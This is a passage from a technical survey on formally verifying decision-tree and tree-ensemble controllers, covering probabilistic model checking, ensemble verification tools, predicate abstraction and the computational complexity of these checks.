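For such approximate trees, they treat the difference between the tree's action and the predictive controller's action as a disturbance. They then prove input-to-state stability, meaning the system settles within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbances. The Lyapunov function is the cost that the predictive controller minimises, and the starting region is one of its level sets. If the difference is small enough at every state in this set, no run leaves it. This argument holds whichever leaf is in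 control, so it avoids the gap in the VIPER proof.

The difficulty is showing that the difference is small enough. Ren and colleagues bound it by

δ + J + (K_tree + K_MPC) · √n · g / 2.

Here the training states form a grid with spacing g, δ is the largest error at those states, J is the largest jump between neighbouring leaves, the two K's measure how steeply each controller's action changes, and n is the number of state variables. The bound includes only one jump, but there may be several leaf borders between a state and the nearest grid point. Even with a corrected bound, the theorem only shows that some error is small enough for stability. The paper doesn't calculate how small the error must be for either test, so it doesn't prove that the four-variable tree is stable.

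### Plants that behave randomly

The standard model of a plant with random behavior is a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions and gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action. A tree chooses one action in each state, so the plant under its control is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

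Suppose a pole in gusty wind can be steady, leaning or fallen. The tree asks whether the pole is leaning and chooses a hard push if it is and a gentle one otherwise. The chances for the next step are:

| State | Action | Steady next | Leaning next | Fallen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | gentle push | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leaning | hard push | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fallen | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

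Let x_S and x_L be the probabilities that the pole ever falls from the steady and the leaning state. Each is the average of the probabilities after the next step:

x_S = 0.9 x_S + 0.1 x_L,

x_L = 0.8 x_S + 0.1 x_L + 0.1.

The only solution is x_S = x_L = 1, so the pole is certain to fall eventually. The same is true of any finite chain in which failure is possible from every state. For such systems, the average time to failure is more informative. It satisfies similar equations, with 1 added to the right-hand side to count each step. The average is 100 steps starting from the steady state and 90 starting from the leaning one.

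Now suppose that the task can also end successfully, with a probability of 0.01 per step while the pole is steady, and that the chance of staying steady drops to 0.89. Starting from the steady state, the pole then has a 53% chance of falling before the task ends successfully. We can test a change to the tree in the same way. If a gentle push in the leaning state led to steady, leaning and fallen with probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, switching to that action at the leaf for the leaning state would reduce the chance of falling from 53% to 28%.

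The finished state leads only to itself, so its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. A program must therefore first find all the states from which failure is impossible and set their failure probabilities to zero.

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm automate this. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the main ways to compute the probabilities, including linear programming and value iteration, which repeatedly updates all the values until they settle. These tools can also handle properties with a time limit, such as "no unsafe position within 30 steps".

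*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) explains how to build the chain without listing every state of the plant. The program COOL-MC starts at the initial state, computes the controller's action there, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of a property such as "reach the goal without a collision on the way", up to a small numerical error. Gross checks neural networks, but the procedure only needs an action for each state, so it works for trees too.

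High agreement with the optimal actions does not guarantee that a distilled tree is safe. In one of the results, a repaired network agreed with the optimal actions in 98.4% of the states in its data set, but the repair had caused it to violate its safety requirement.

### Trees checked with Storm and PRISM

*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent set of checks on trees. Its tool computes an optimal controller with Storm, fits a small tree to it, and checks the tree with Storm before returning it. The tree's result from the initial state must be within a chosen tolerance ε of the optimum. If it isn't, the tool simplifies less aggressively and tries again.

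In one example, a robot must cross a hillside to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides downhill in 10% of its moves. An exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that make no difference reduces the tree to 21 nodes, and a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, 34 of which have between 40,000 and 500,000 states. The tool solved all but one within 20 minutes on a single processor core. With a tolerance of 0.01, 30 of the trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 were a single leaf. If a leaf's action isn't available in some state, the controller picks an available one at random, and the guarantee includes these random choices.

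For trees with fewer than 50 nodes, the tool also tries removing one question at a time and has Storm check each resulting tree. This whole stage has a five-minute limit, so a single check probably takes only seconds on many of these models.

For safety, the tolerance needs to be chosen carefully because it is absolute. If the best possible controller fails with probability 0.001, a tree within 0.01 of it may fail with probability 0.011, eleven times as often.

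Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, instead search for the best tree of a given depth, also using Storm. They report results for some larger models:

| System | States | Questions in the tree | Score (0 = random, 1 = optimal) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire protocol, first version | 212,000 | 14 | 1 | 531 s |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 308,000 | 0 | 1 | 103 s |
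| Pac-Man | 853,000 | 6 | 0.76 | 1,360 s |
| Self-stabilising protocol, 20 processes | 1 million | 0 | 1 | 547 s |
| FireWire protocol, second version | 1.1 million | 8 | 0.85 | 3,135 s |

These times include the search, so checking a finished tree takes less time. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 in 30 minutes while losing less than 1% of its performance.

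Most of these models are communication protocols or puzzles, which already have a finite number of states. A physical plant's state space must first be divided into cells, and the result then applies to the divided model. With 30 intervals for each of its four variables, the cart-pole would have 810,000 cells, which is within the range of these experiments. With 100 intervals it would have 100 million. The transition probabilities are also rarely known exactly, but Storm can work with ranges instead of single numbers (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*).

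A chain can also represent uncertainty about the tree itself. Farooq and Iqbal translate distilled trees into PRISM models in which each leaf takes its own action with a probability equal to the share of its examples on which the tree and the network agree (0.94 on average), and otherwise takes a random action. This treats disagreements as random, but a network may deviate from the tree in the same few states every time. If those states are the dangerous ones, the computed probability of failure could be far too low. The model doesn't describe the tree exactly either, because a deployed tree always takes its leaf's action.

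When a model is too large to check, one option is to learn a tree from smaller versions of the same system. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, do this for systems whose size depends on a parameter, such as the number of processes. In a small example, a system has to pass through k blocks in a row, with a 50% chance of getting stuck permanently each time it moves to the next. A short calculation proves that a tree with one question is optimal for every k and succeeds with probability 0.5^(k−1). For most systems no such formula is available, and Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how close the tree is to the optimum on models too large for exact methods.

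## What changes when the controller is an ensemble of trees?

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random part of the training data and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. An ensemble controller adds up the scores that all the trees give each action and takes the action with the highest total. Every tree contributes to every decision, unlike in the mixtures of Vasic and colleagues, where a gate picks a single tree.

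Leaf enumeration works for a single tree because each leaf has one action. In an ensemble, a leaf holds only part of a score, and the action depends on one leaf from each tree. If there are M trees with L leaves each, there are L^M combinations of leaves. For 20 trees with 16 leaves each, that is about 10^24 combinations, which would take 38 million years to check at a billion per second. Many combinations can never occur because the boxes of their leaves don't overlap, but a program first has to identify them.

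### Two trees for the cart-pole

A small example is the five-node cart-pole tree with its actions replaced by scores and a second tree added. The controller pushes right if the total score is positive and left if it is negative.

| Leaf | Box | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | θ ≤ −0.014 | −2 |
| A2 | θ > −0.014, ω ≤ −0.201 | −4 |
| A3 | θ > −0.014, ω > −0.201 | +2 |
| B1 | θ ≤ 0, ω ≤ 0.4 | −1 |
| B2 | θ > 0, ω ≤ 0.4 | +3 |
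| B3 | ω > 0.4 | +5 |

Of the nine combinations, seven can occur:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −3, left | impossible | +3, right |
| A2 | −5, left | −1, left | impossible |
| A3 | +1, right | +5, right | +7, right |

A1 and B2 can't occur together because θ can't be both below −0.014 and above 0. The ensemble differs from the original tree only when A1 and B3 occur together, meaning the pole leans left but is already swinging right at more than 0.4 radians per second. In that case the original tree pushes left, while the ensemble pushes right, which slows the swing.

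Now consider the rule "if ω ≤ −0.3, push left". Its condition excludes leaves A3 and B3. The simplest check adds each tree's highest remaining score, −2 and +3, and gets +1, so it can't prove the rule. But these scores belong to A1 and B2, which never occur together. The three combinations that do occur have totals of −3, −5 and −1, all below zero, so the rule holds. In a large ensemble, it is hard to find the highest total, or an upper bound on it that is below zero, without listing all the combinations.

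### Four ways to search the combinations

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Each distinct question in the ensemble gets one of these unknowns, and each leaf gets a continuous unknown between 0 and 1. The constraints force exactly one leaf per tree to have the value 1 and the others 0. In the example, let p stand for "θ ≤ −0.014" and q for "θ ≤ 0". The first implies the second, which the program expresses as the constraint p ≤ q. Leaf A1 needs p = 1 and leaf B2 needs q = 0, so this constraint rules out their combination. They used the program to find the smallest change to an input that flips the ensemble's answer, but the same constraints work for maximising a score. The program's size grows only with the total number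 of leaves, but solving it can take exponential time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues represent the ensemble as a graph instead. Each leaf is a node, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. A combination of leaves can occur exactly when every two of them are joined, which makes the combination a clique. Checking pairs is enough because boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common point, which isn't always true of other shapes, such as discs.

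A program can therefore merge two trees by finding every pair of leaves that overlap and storing each overlap as a new box. It then merges the result with the third tree, and so on. Merging the two cart-pole trees gives the seven boxes above. This takes too long for large ensembles, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups and add up the highest score from each group. The sum is an upper bound on the ensemble's highest score, and it tightens as the groups grow.

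Merging works best when there are few input variables. The 20 trees with 16 leaves each contain 300 questions. If these are spread evenly over the four cart-pole variables, they cut the state space into at most 76^4 (about 33 million) boxes, far fewer than 10^24.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani that splits the input region only where necessary. VoTE first computes a lower and an upper bound on the total score over the whole region. If these bounds settle the question, it stops. Otherwise it divides the region along the leaves of one tree and computes new bounds for each part. For the rule above, the first bounds are −5 and +1, which don't settle the question, so VoTE divides the region along tree A into A1 and A2. In A1, only B1 is possible and the total is −3. In A2, the total lies between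 −5 and −1. The total is negative in both parts, so the rule holds and VoTE doesn't need to divide along tree B.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, which builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time and always extends the one with the highest value. The value of a partial combination is the sum of its leaves' scores plus, for each remaining tree, the highest score of any leaf that overlaps with all the leaves chosen so far. This value can be higher than the best total the combination can reach, but never lower. In the example, A1 has the value −2 − 1 = −3 and A2 has −4 + 3 = −1, so Veritas extends A2 first and finds the combination with B2, whose total is −1. No other value on the list is higher, so −1 is the maximum.

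The search can also stop early. The highest value on the list is always an upper bound on the maximum, and checking a rule only requires determining whether the maximum is below zero. In the example, the bound falls to −1 after the first tree, so the search can stop there.

Veritas can find complete combinations sooner by multiplying the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor ε below 1. Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is then at most the total found divided by ε. This bound can fail when scores are negative. For example, if the true maximum is −1 and the search finds it with ε = 0.5, the bound would be −2. Adding a constant to all the leaves of a tree so that no score is negative avoids the problem.

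When a controller has more than two actions, comparing one action with each of the others separately can give wrong results, as Devos, Cascioli and Davis show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (2024). For example, suppose three actions score 2, 1 and 3 in one state and 2, 3 and 1 in another. The first action beats the second in one state and the third in the other, so each comparison finds a state where it wins. But the controller doesn't choose it in either state, because another action scores higher.

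### How large can the ensemble be?

Most published running times are for pointwise robustness, often of programs that recognise images. Checking pointwise robustness is easier than checking a rule over a large region, because only the leaves near one input matter. In 2019, Chen and colleagues' method took 12.6 seconds per image for an ensemble of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits, while the mixed-integer program took about ten minutes. Veritas later improved on this method, reaching the same bound faster in 98% of cases in tests on digits, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

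Verification time can grow much faster than the number of trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check ensembles of depth 10 on about 10,500 images of digits, allowing every pixel to change slightly. Going from 25 to 50 trees increased the total time from 293 to 23,292 seconds for boosted trees and from 12 to 7,636 seconds for random forests. With 75 trees, neither check finished. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took up 34% of the time, so the average time per image does little to predict how long another image will take.

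These figures are several years old, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still finds that verification time grows exponentially with model size. It reports times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data set. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests in that paper, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees. In VoTE's tests at depth 10, random forests were faster to verify, so it remains unclear which kind is easier.

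*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) extends verification by estimating the share of inputs that violate a rule and describing the regions where they lie. The paper studies fairness, but the same information about a controller would help an engineer distinguish a tiny region of bad states from a large one.

### Abstract states for the closed loop

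A solver formula for the closed loop can represent each tree's score as a separate variable, with one implication per leaf, and then add the scores. This avoids listing the combinations of leaves. For the 20 trees with 16 leaves each, it takes 320 implications per step. But the solver then has to handle the combinations of leaves and the sequence of decisions at the same time.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, avoid reasoning about whole sequences. They group the states by a few yes/no statements, called predicates. All states with the same answers form one abstract state. Their method then works as follows:

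1. For each pair of abstract states and each action, ask a solver whether the controller chooses this action in some state of the first group and whether the action can lead to a state of the second. If so, draw an arrow between the groups.
2. Look for a path of arrows from a group with start states to a group with error states. If there is none, the controller is safe.
3. If there is a path, check whether a real run follows it. If so, the controller is unsafe.
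4. Otherwise, add predicates that rule out this false counterexample and start again.

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 of a corridor with a wall at position 10. The controller moves it forward by one at positions 0 to 6 and, because of a flaw in training, also at position 9. Everywhere else the robot stays where it is. With the single predicate "x ≤ 9", there is an arrow from the group of positions 0 to 9 to the wall, because the robot moves from 9 to 10. No real run reaches 9, since the robot stops at 7. Adding the predicate "x ≤ 7" splits off positions 8 and 9. No arrow leads out of the group from 0 to 7, so the robot never hits the wall, however long it runs.

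Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, used the same method for neural networks. Its main advantage over bounded model checking, as they point out, is that the solver only has to handle one decision at a time. The disadvantage is that k predicates can produce up to 2^k groups. The plant must also be simple. In the models of Jain and colleagues, each variable's next value is either a linear function of the state or any value in a fixed interval, so the cart-pole equations would have to be approximated first.

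Their definition of safety is also weaker than the usual reach-avoid property. A controller passes if no run enters an error state before reaching the goal, but it doesn't have to reach the goal. The robot in the corridor would pass even if its goal were at position 8. Jain and colleagues used only simulation to measure how often the goal is reached.

### Constraints as penalty trees

Jain and colleagues use Veritas to answer the questions in step 1, but Veritas accepts only intervals for single variables. A question about the robot also has to include the equation x′ = x + 1, which links its old position x to its new position x′.

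They solve this by adding trees that penalise the chosen action whenever the constraint is violated. The penalty is the lowest possible total score of any action minus the highest. If all totals lie between −5 and 7, the penalty is −12. An action that scored 7 would then fall to −5, the lowest possible total, and could at most tie with the others. Veritas looks for a strict win, so it finds no solution that violates the constraint.

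For whole-number variables, each violating assignment gets its own tree, which outputs the penalty for that assignment and 0 for all others. In the corridor, x and x′ have 121 possible pairs of values, and 111 of them violate x′ = x + 1, so the encoding needs 111 small trees. A constraint on four such variables would have 14,641 assignments. The method is therefore practical only if each constraint involves few variables.

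A real-valued variable can take infinitely many values, but the ensemble's output depends only on which interval between thresholds each value falls in. Jain and colleagues therefore penalise each combination of intervals in which the constraint can't hold. In their example, the constraint is y = x + 1, and the thresholds are 1.3 for x and 2.4 for y. If x is below 1.3, y must be below 2.3, so the combination x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4 gets a penalty.

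This doesn't always work for several constraints at once, although the paper claims it does. The constraints y = x and y = x + 1 can never hold together, but each can hold somewhere in a large box, so neither gives the box a penalty. Veritas may then report an arrow that doesn't exist. Extra arrows can only cause false alarms, so the method remains sound. The problem doesn't arise for whole numbers, because their penalties apply to individual assignments.

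Some conditions also contain "or". Splitting a query with ten such conditions, each with three alternatives, would produce 3^10, or 59,049, separate queries. Jain and colleagues instead add a variable for each alternative that records whether it holds. One tree per condition then gives a penalty if none of its alternatives holds.

They use this encoding mainly for actions that aren't available in every state. For instance, a truck can't unload a package it isn't carrying. With what they call applicability filtering, the controller takes the highest-scoring available action. Penalty trees lower the scores of unavailable actions. If every action is penalised, a dummy action with the lowest normal score prevents Veritas from choosing one of them.

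### Blocks, trucks, aircraft parts and a robot

Jain and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem. Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) and Transport (delivering packages by truck) are standard planning problems. Beluga comes from a logistics task at Airbus, where transport planes bring aircraft parts that a factory may need in a different order. The controller can store parts on racks, and a state is unsafe if all the racks are full. In Turtlebot, a small robot with laser distance sensors can turn left, turn right or drive forward. It starts a given number of steps from an obstacle and must not hit it.

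The Turtlebot model over-approximates the nonlinear changes in the sensor readings with intervals, so an unsafe run in the model may be a false alarm.

For each problem, Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate a neural network. They tried both boosted trees and random forests, with 5 to 30 trees and depths of 4 to 15. For the three planning problems, they ran each ensemble from 10,000 random starts, discarded those that failed and kept the one with the highest reward. Every check had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

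The paper first compares Veritas with two general-purpose solvers, the SMT solver Z3 and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. Gurobi was competitive on the smallest Blocksworld problems. On every other problem, Veritas was at least ten times faster than both solvers. The paper doesn't give individual times for this comparison.

In almost all cases, the ensembles chose nearly the same actions as their teacher networks, earned the same reward and reached the goal equally often. Only Beluga was sometimes hard to learn. The ensembles were also faster to verify than the networks, often by several orders of magnitude, with one exception in Transport. Some ensembles passed verification within seconds, while the check of the network reached the 12-hour limit.

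One of the Turtlebot networks was unsafe, but the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe. At the last step before the wall, the network drives the robot forward, while the ensembles turn it. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference. The example shows that proving an ensemble safe doesn't prove that the network it imitates is safe.

Finally, they translated the ensembles into the input language of nuXmv, an established model checker, and tried six of its methods. One of them also uses predicate abstraction but doesn't have a special solver for trees, and it ran out of memory on every problem. The other five gave mixed results:

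| Problem | Jain and colleagues' method compared with nuXmv |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld | better |
| Transport | mostly better |
| Transport with an extra input, and Beluga, without filtering | about equal |
| Transport with an extra input, and Beluga, with filtering | some nuXmv methods better |
| Turtlebot | better (nuXmv solved nothing) |

The best nuXmv method varied by problem, so an engineer would have to try several. Still, these results don't support a general claim that tree ensembles need a specialised method.

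### Following sets of states with decision diagrams

A newer method, presented by Schubert and Höller (2026) in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, uses no abstract states. It writes each state as a row of bits and stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Like a tree, such a diagram tests one bit at a time, but identical parts are stored only once, so a small diagram can describe a huge set. The program begins with the set of start states and repeatedly computes all the states that can follow, until it finds an error state or no new states appear. This is the fixpoint test of Schilling and colleagues applied to a finite state space, where the sets are exact and therefore cause no false alarms.

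At each step, the program must compute in which states the ensemble chooses each action. It turns every tree into a diagram with scores at the ends, adds the diagrams and picks the highest score. Doing this in advance for all possible states often took far longer than the search. Schubert and Höller's best version does it at every step, but only for the states the search has just reached.

They compared this version with the method of Jain and colleagues on the same whole-number problems, without applicability filtering and with the same time and memory limits. The number after each name gives the size of the problem:

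| Problem | Type | Trees | Maximum depth | Predicate abstraction | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld-4 | boosted | 20 | 4 | 4 s | 2 s |
| Blocksworld-6 | forest | 10 | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| Blocksworld-6 | boosted | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Blocksworld-8 | boosted | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Blocksworld-8 | boosted | 20 | 8 | not solved | not solved |
| Transport | forest | 20 | 15 | not solved | not solved |
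| Beluga-6 | forest | 20 | 6 | 26 s | 4 s |

The new method is much faster on the hard problems, but it solves only 27 of the 30 cases, one more than predicate abstraction. Computing the choices in advance solved two further cases, both random forests of depth 15, in one to two and a half hours depending on the version. No method solved the remaining case, the Blocksworld-8 ensemble with 20 boosted trees, though Schubert and Höller could rule out unsafe runs of up to 28 steps. The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty, since a boosted ensemble with 30 trees of the same depth took less than half an hour on a problem of the same size.

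Some of the easy successes probably mean little. In five of the six Beluga cases, the search ended after a single step. A controller can hardly deliver all the parts in one step, so it more likely chose an unavailable action at the start and got stuck. Without filtering, nothing prevents this, and a stuck system counts as safe.

Both methods ignore how likely each outcome of an action is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the abstraction to systems where these probabilities are known. The paper does this for neural networks, but the abstraction doesn't depend on the type of controller, so Veritas could in principle run the corresponding checks on tree ensembles.

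## Which of these checks are tractable, and what makes the others hard?

Leaf enumeration checks a rule on a single tree in a fraction of a second, whereas some of the ensemble checks in the previous section found no answer in 12 hours. Complexity theory explains much of this difference. It sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case, whichever algorithm one uses. Four terms matter here:

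- A problem takes polynomial time if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps below a fixed power of the input's size.
- A problem is NP-complete if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one is as hard as for any problem of this kind. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.
- PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
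- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input.

| Question | Single tree | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input break the rule? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does any input within distance ε change the action? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does any run fail within k steps? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | open |
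| Does any run ever fail? | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units each compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The last two rows are for an extremely simple plant, which only adds the action to the state or makes the action the new state. In those rows, k is written in binary, so one more digit doubles the time limit.

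Each check is a search for a violation. In the NP-complete cases, running the controller on a violating input is a short proof that the violation exists. No comparably short proof is known for the absence of violations.

### Why one tree is easy and many are hard

A tree's description lists every leaf, and so every case a checker has to consider. Checking the leaves one by one therefore takes polynomial time, even for rules that need a linear program at each leaf. But the description of an ensemble or a network is short compared with the number of regions it creates.

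*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* proves that the rule question is NP-complete for ensembles. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a known hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes all the clauses true. The reduction translates every case of 3-SAT into a question about an ensemble, so a fast method for ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

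The reduction in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* builds one tree for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, treating an input above 0.5 as true and any other as false. Suppose the formula has 13 clauses, one of which is x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃. This clause is false only if x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. Its tree gives the leaf for that case a score of −13 and the other three leaves +1. The total score over all the trees is 13 if every clause is true and at most −13 + 12 = −1 if any clause is false, so some input has a positive total exactly when the formula has a solution.

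The same construction covers robustness if one starts from an input with a negative total and allows a distance large enough to reach every combination of true and false.

Each tree in this construction has only three questions, so keeping the trees small doesn't make the problem easy, but the construction needs many trees and many variables. Chen and colleagues show that the exact robustness check takes at most on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller, for K trees with up to n leaves each and d variables. The problem is therefore polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of variables is fixed. For 20 trees with 16 leaves and the four cart-pole variables, the first expression is about 10^24 and the second about 1.7 × 10^11. For an image with 784 pixels, the second is too large to be useful.

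Training can also make an ensemble easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* trains "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same variable lie far apart. A small change in one variable can then cross a threshold in at most one tree. The trees no longer interact, so the time for a robustness check grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble. The check still covers only small changes around one input, so it does not prove a rule about a large region.

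### The proof for networks and its repair

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, also used 3-SAT to argue that the rule question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In their construction, true is 1 and false is 0, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the question is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

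But a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a small number, and require the result to be between 0 and ε. They claim that this forces x to be close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. If every input is ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true. The printed construction would therefore report a solution for every 3-SAT problem, including those that have none.

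Sälzer and Lange replace the test with |x − ½| = ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. A ReLU network can compute the left side as max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½).

Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, which has to show that a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues use the violating input itself as the solution, but they don't show that its numbers have few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead record, for each ReLU unit, whether its weighted sum is positive. Once these signs are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a suitable input or show that there is none. With this repair, the original claim holds. If the network has only r ReLU units, there are at most 2^r combinations of signs to try, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed r.

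The problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange's construction for this case also shows that robustness is hard to check, although they don't present it that way. All inputs lie within ½ of the point (½, …, ½), where the output is at most 0, and the problem is to decide whether any input brings the output to m/2, where m is the number of inputs. If the controller changes its action at m/2, this is the same as checking robustness at that point. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) likewise lists finding the smallest disturbance that changes a network's answer among the NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

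Having few inputs helps less with networks than with ensembles. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule question is NP-hard for deep networks even with only one input. An ensemble with one input and 300 questions divides the line into at most 301 intervals, which a program can check one by one. In a network, each layer can fold the line again and double the number of linear pieces, so fifty hidden layers of two units each can produce 2^50 pieces, or about 10^15.

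A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each has up to about n^(hd) linear pieces. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm can in general do much better than going through all of them, under a standard assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT. A network with one hidden layer has up to about n^d pieces, which is comparable to the bound for ensembles, so the additional difficulty comes from depth.

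### A tree that runs a program

A single tree loses its advantage in a closed loop. Schilling and colleagues prove this for what they call state-independent dynamics, where the plant just adds the action to the state (x′ = x + u in discrete time). Although such a plant does no computing of its own, the state can serve as memory and the tree as the program.

The hardness proof for the question with a time limit encodes a linear bounded automaton, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of fixed length, moving one cell at a time. It has finitely many internal states, and a table of rules determines what it does for each state and symbol. Deciding whether it accepts a given input word is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

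The encoding represents everything by whole numbers. Each tape cell gets one state variable, which holds the number of the symbol in that cell. Another variable holds the internal state, and one more holds the position on the tape. The tree works in three stages:

1. It finds the internal state by asking whether that variable is at most 0, at most 1, and so on.
2. It finds the position in the same way.
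3. It finds the symbol in the cell at that position.

The leaf at the end corresponds to one combination of internal state, position and symbol. The rule for that combination fixes the new values, and the leaf's action is the new values minus the old ones. Adding this action to the plant's state completes one step of the automaton.

In the example by Schilling and colleagues, the tape has three cells, containing a left end marker, the symbol 1 and a right end marker. The symbols 0 and 1 are encoded as themselves, and the left and right markers as 2 and 3. The internal state starts at 0, and 2 means "accept". The position starts at cell 1, counting from 0. The full state lists the cells, the internal state and the position, so it starts as (2, 1, 3, 0, 1). The rule for this case replaces the 1 with a 0, accepts and moves right. Adding the leaf's action, (0, −1, 0, 2, 1), gives the next state,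 (2, 0, 3, 2, 2), which is in the goal set.

This tree has 3 · 3 · 4 = 36 leaves, one for each combination of internal state, position and symbol. The number of nodes grows with the product of these three numbers, not with their sum as the paper states. The product is still polynomial, so the proof is still valid.

The time limit is the number of situations the automaton can be in, because after that many steps it must be repeating itself. In the example, the limit is 576. For a word of 20 letters with the same symbols and internal states, the limit is about 10^15, which takes only 16 decimal digits to write, so a short question can require a very long run.

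Schilling and colleagues argue that the problem is in PSPACE by describing a procedure that guesses a start state and simulates one run, storing only the current state and a step counter. Like the argument by Katz and colleagues, this one has a gap because it doesn't limit the number of digits in the guess. In discrete time, the gap is easy to close. After any number of steps, the state is the start state plus a sum of actions, so every condition along the run is a linear inequality in the start state, with numbers of manageable length. If such inequalities have a solution, they also have one of manageable length.

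Without a time limit, three state variables are enough to make the problem undecidable. Schilling and colleagues show this by encoding a two-counter machine, whose programs use two whole-number counters and four instructions: add one, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, and stop. These machines can compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard model of a general computer) can, so no program can decide for every one of them whether it ever stops.

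Two of the state variables are the counters, and the third is the current line number. The tree first branches on the line number. For "add one", it goes straight to a leaf that raises the counter and the line number by 1. For "subtract one" and for a jump, it first tests whether the counter is at most 0. The "stop" leaf sets the line number to 0, which is the goal. The system reaches the goal exactly when the program stops, so a general method for unbounded reach-avoid properties would solve an undecidable problem.

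Both results also hold for ensembles, because a single tree is an ensemble of one. The memory bound holds too, since adding up the trees' scores takes little memory.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a similar encoding for ReLU networks. The plant only copies the network's output into the next state, and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough for the encoding. A single wide hidden layer also works if each step of the loop computes one of the original layers.

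These results don't rule out proofs for particular systems. The fixpoint test isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it did for the cart-pole tree, which proves that the tree keeps the pole's angle within its bound forever. For pure safety with the simple plant above, a program that checks one step, then two, and so on will eventually find a failing run if there is one, but no program can recognise every safe system.

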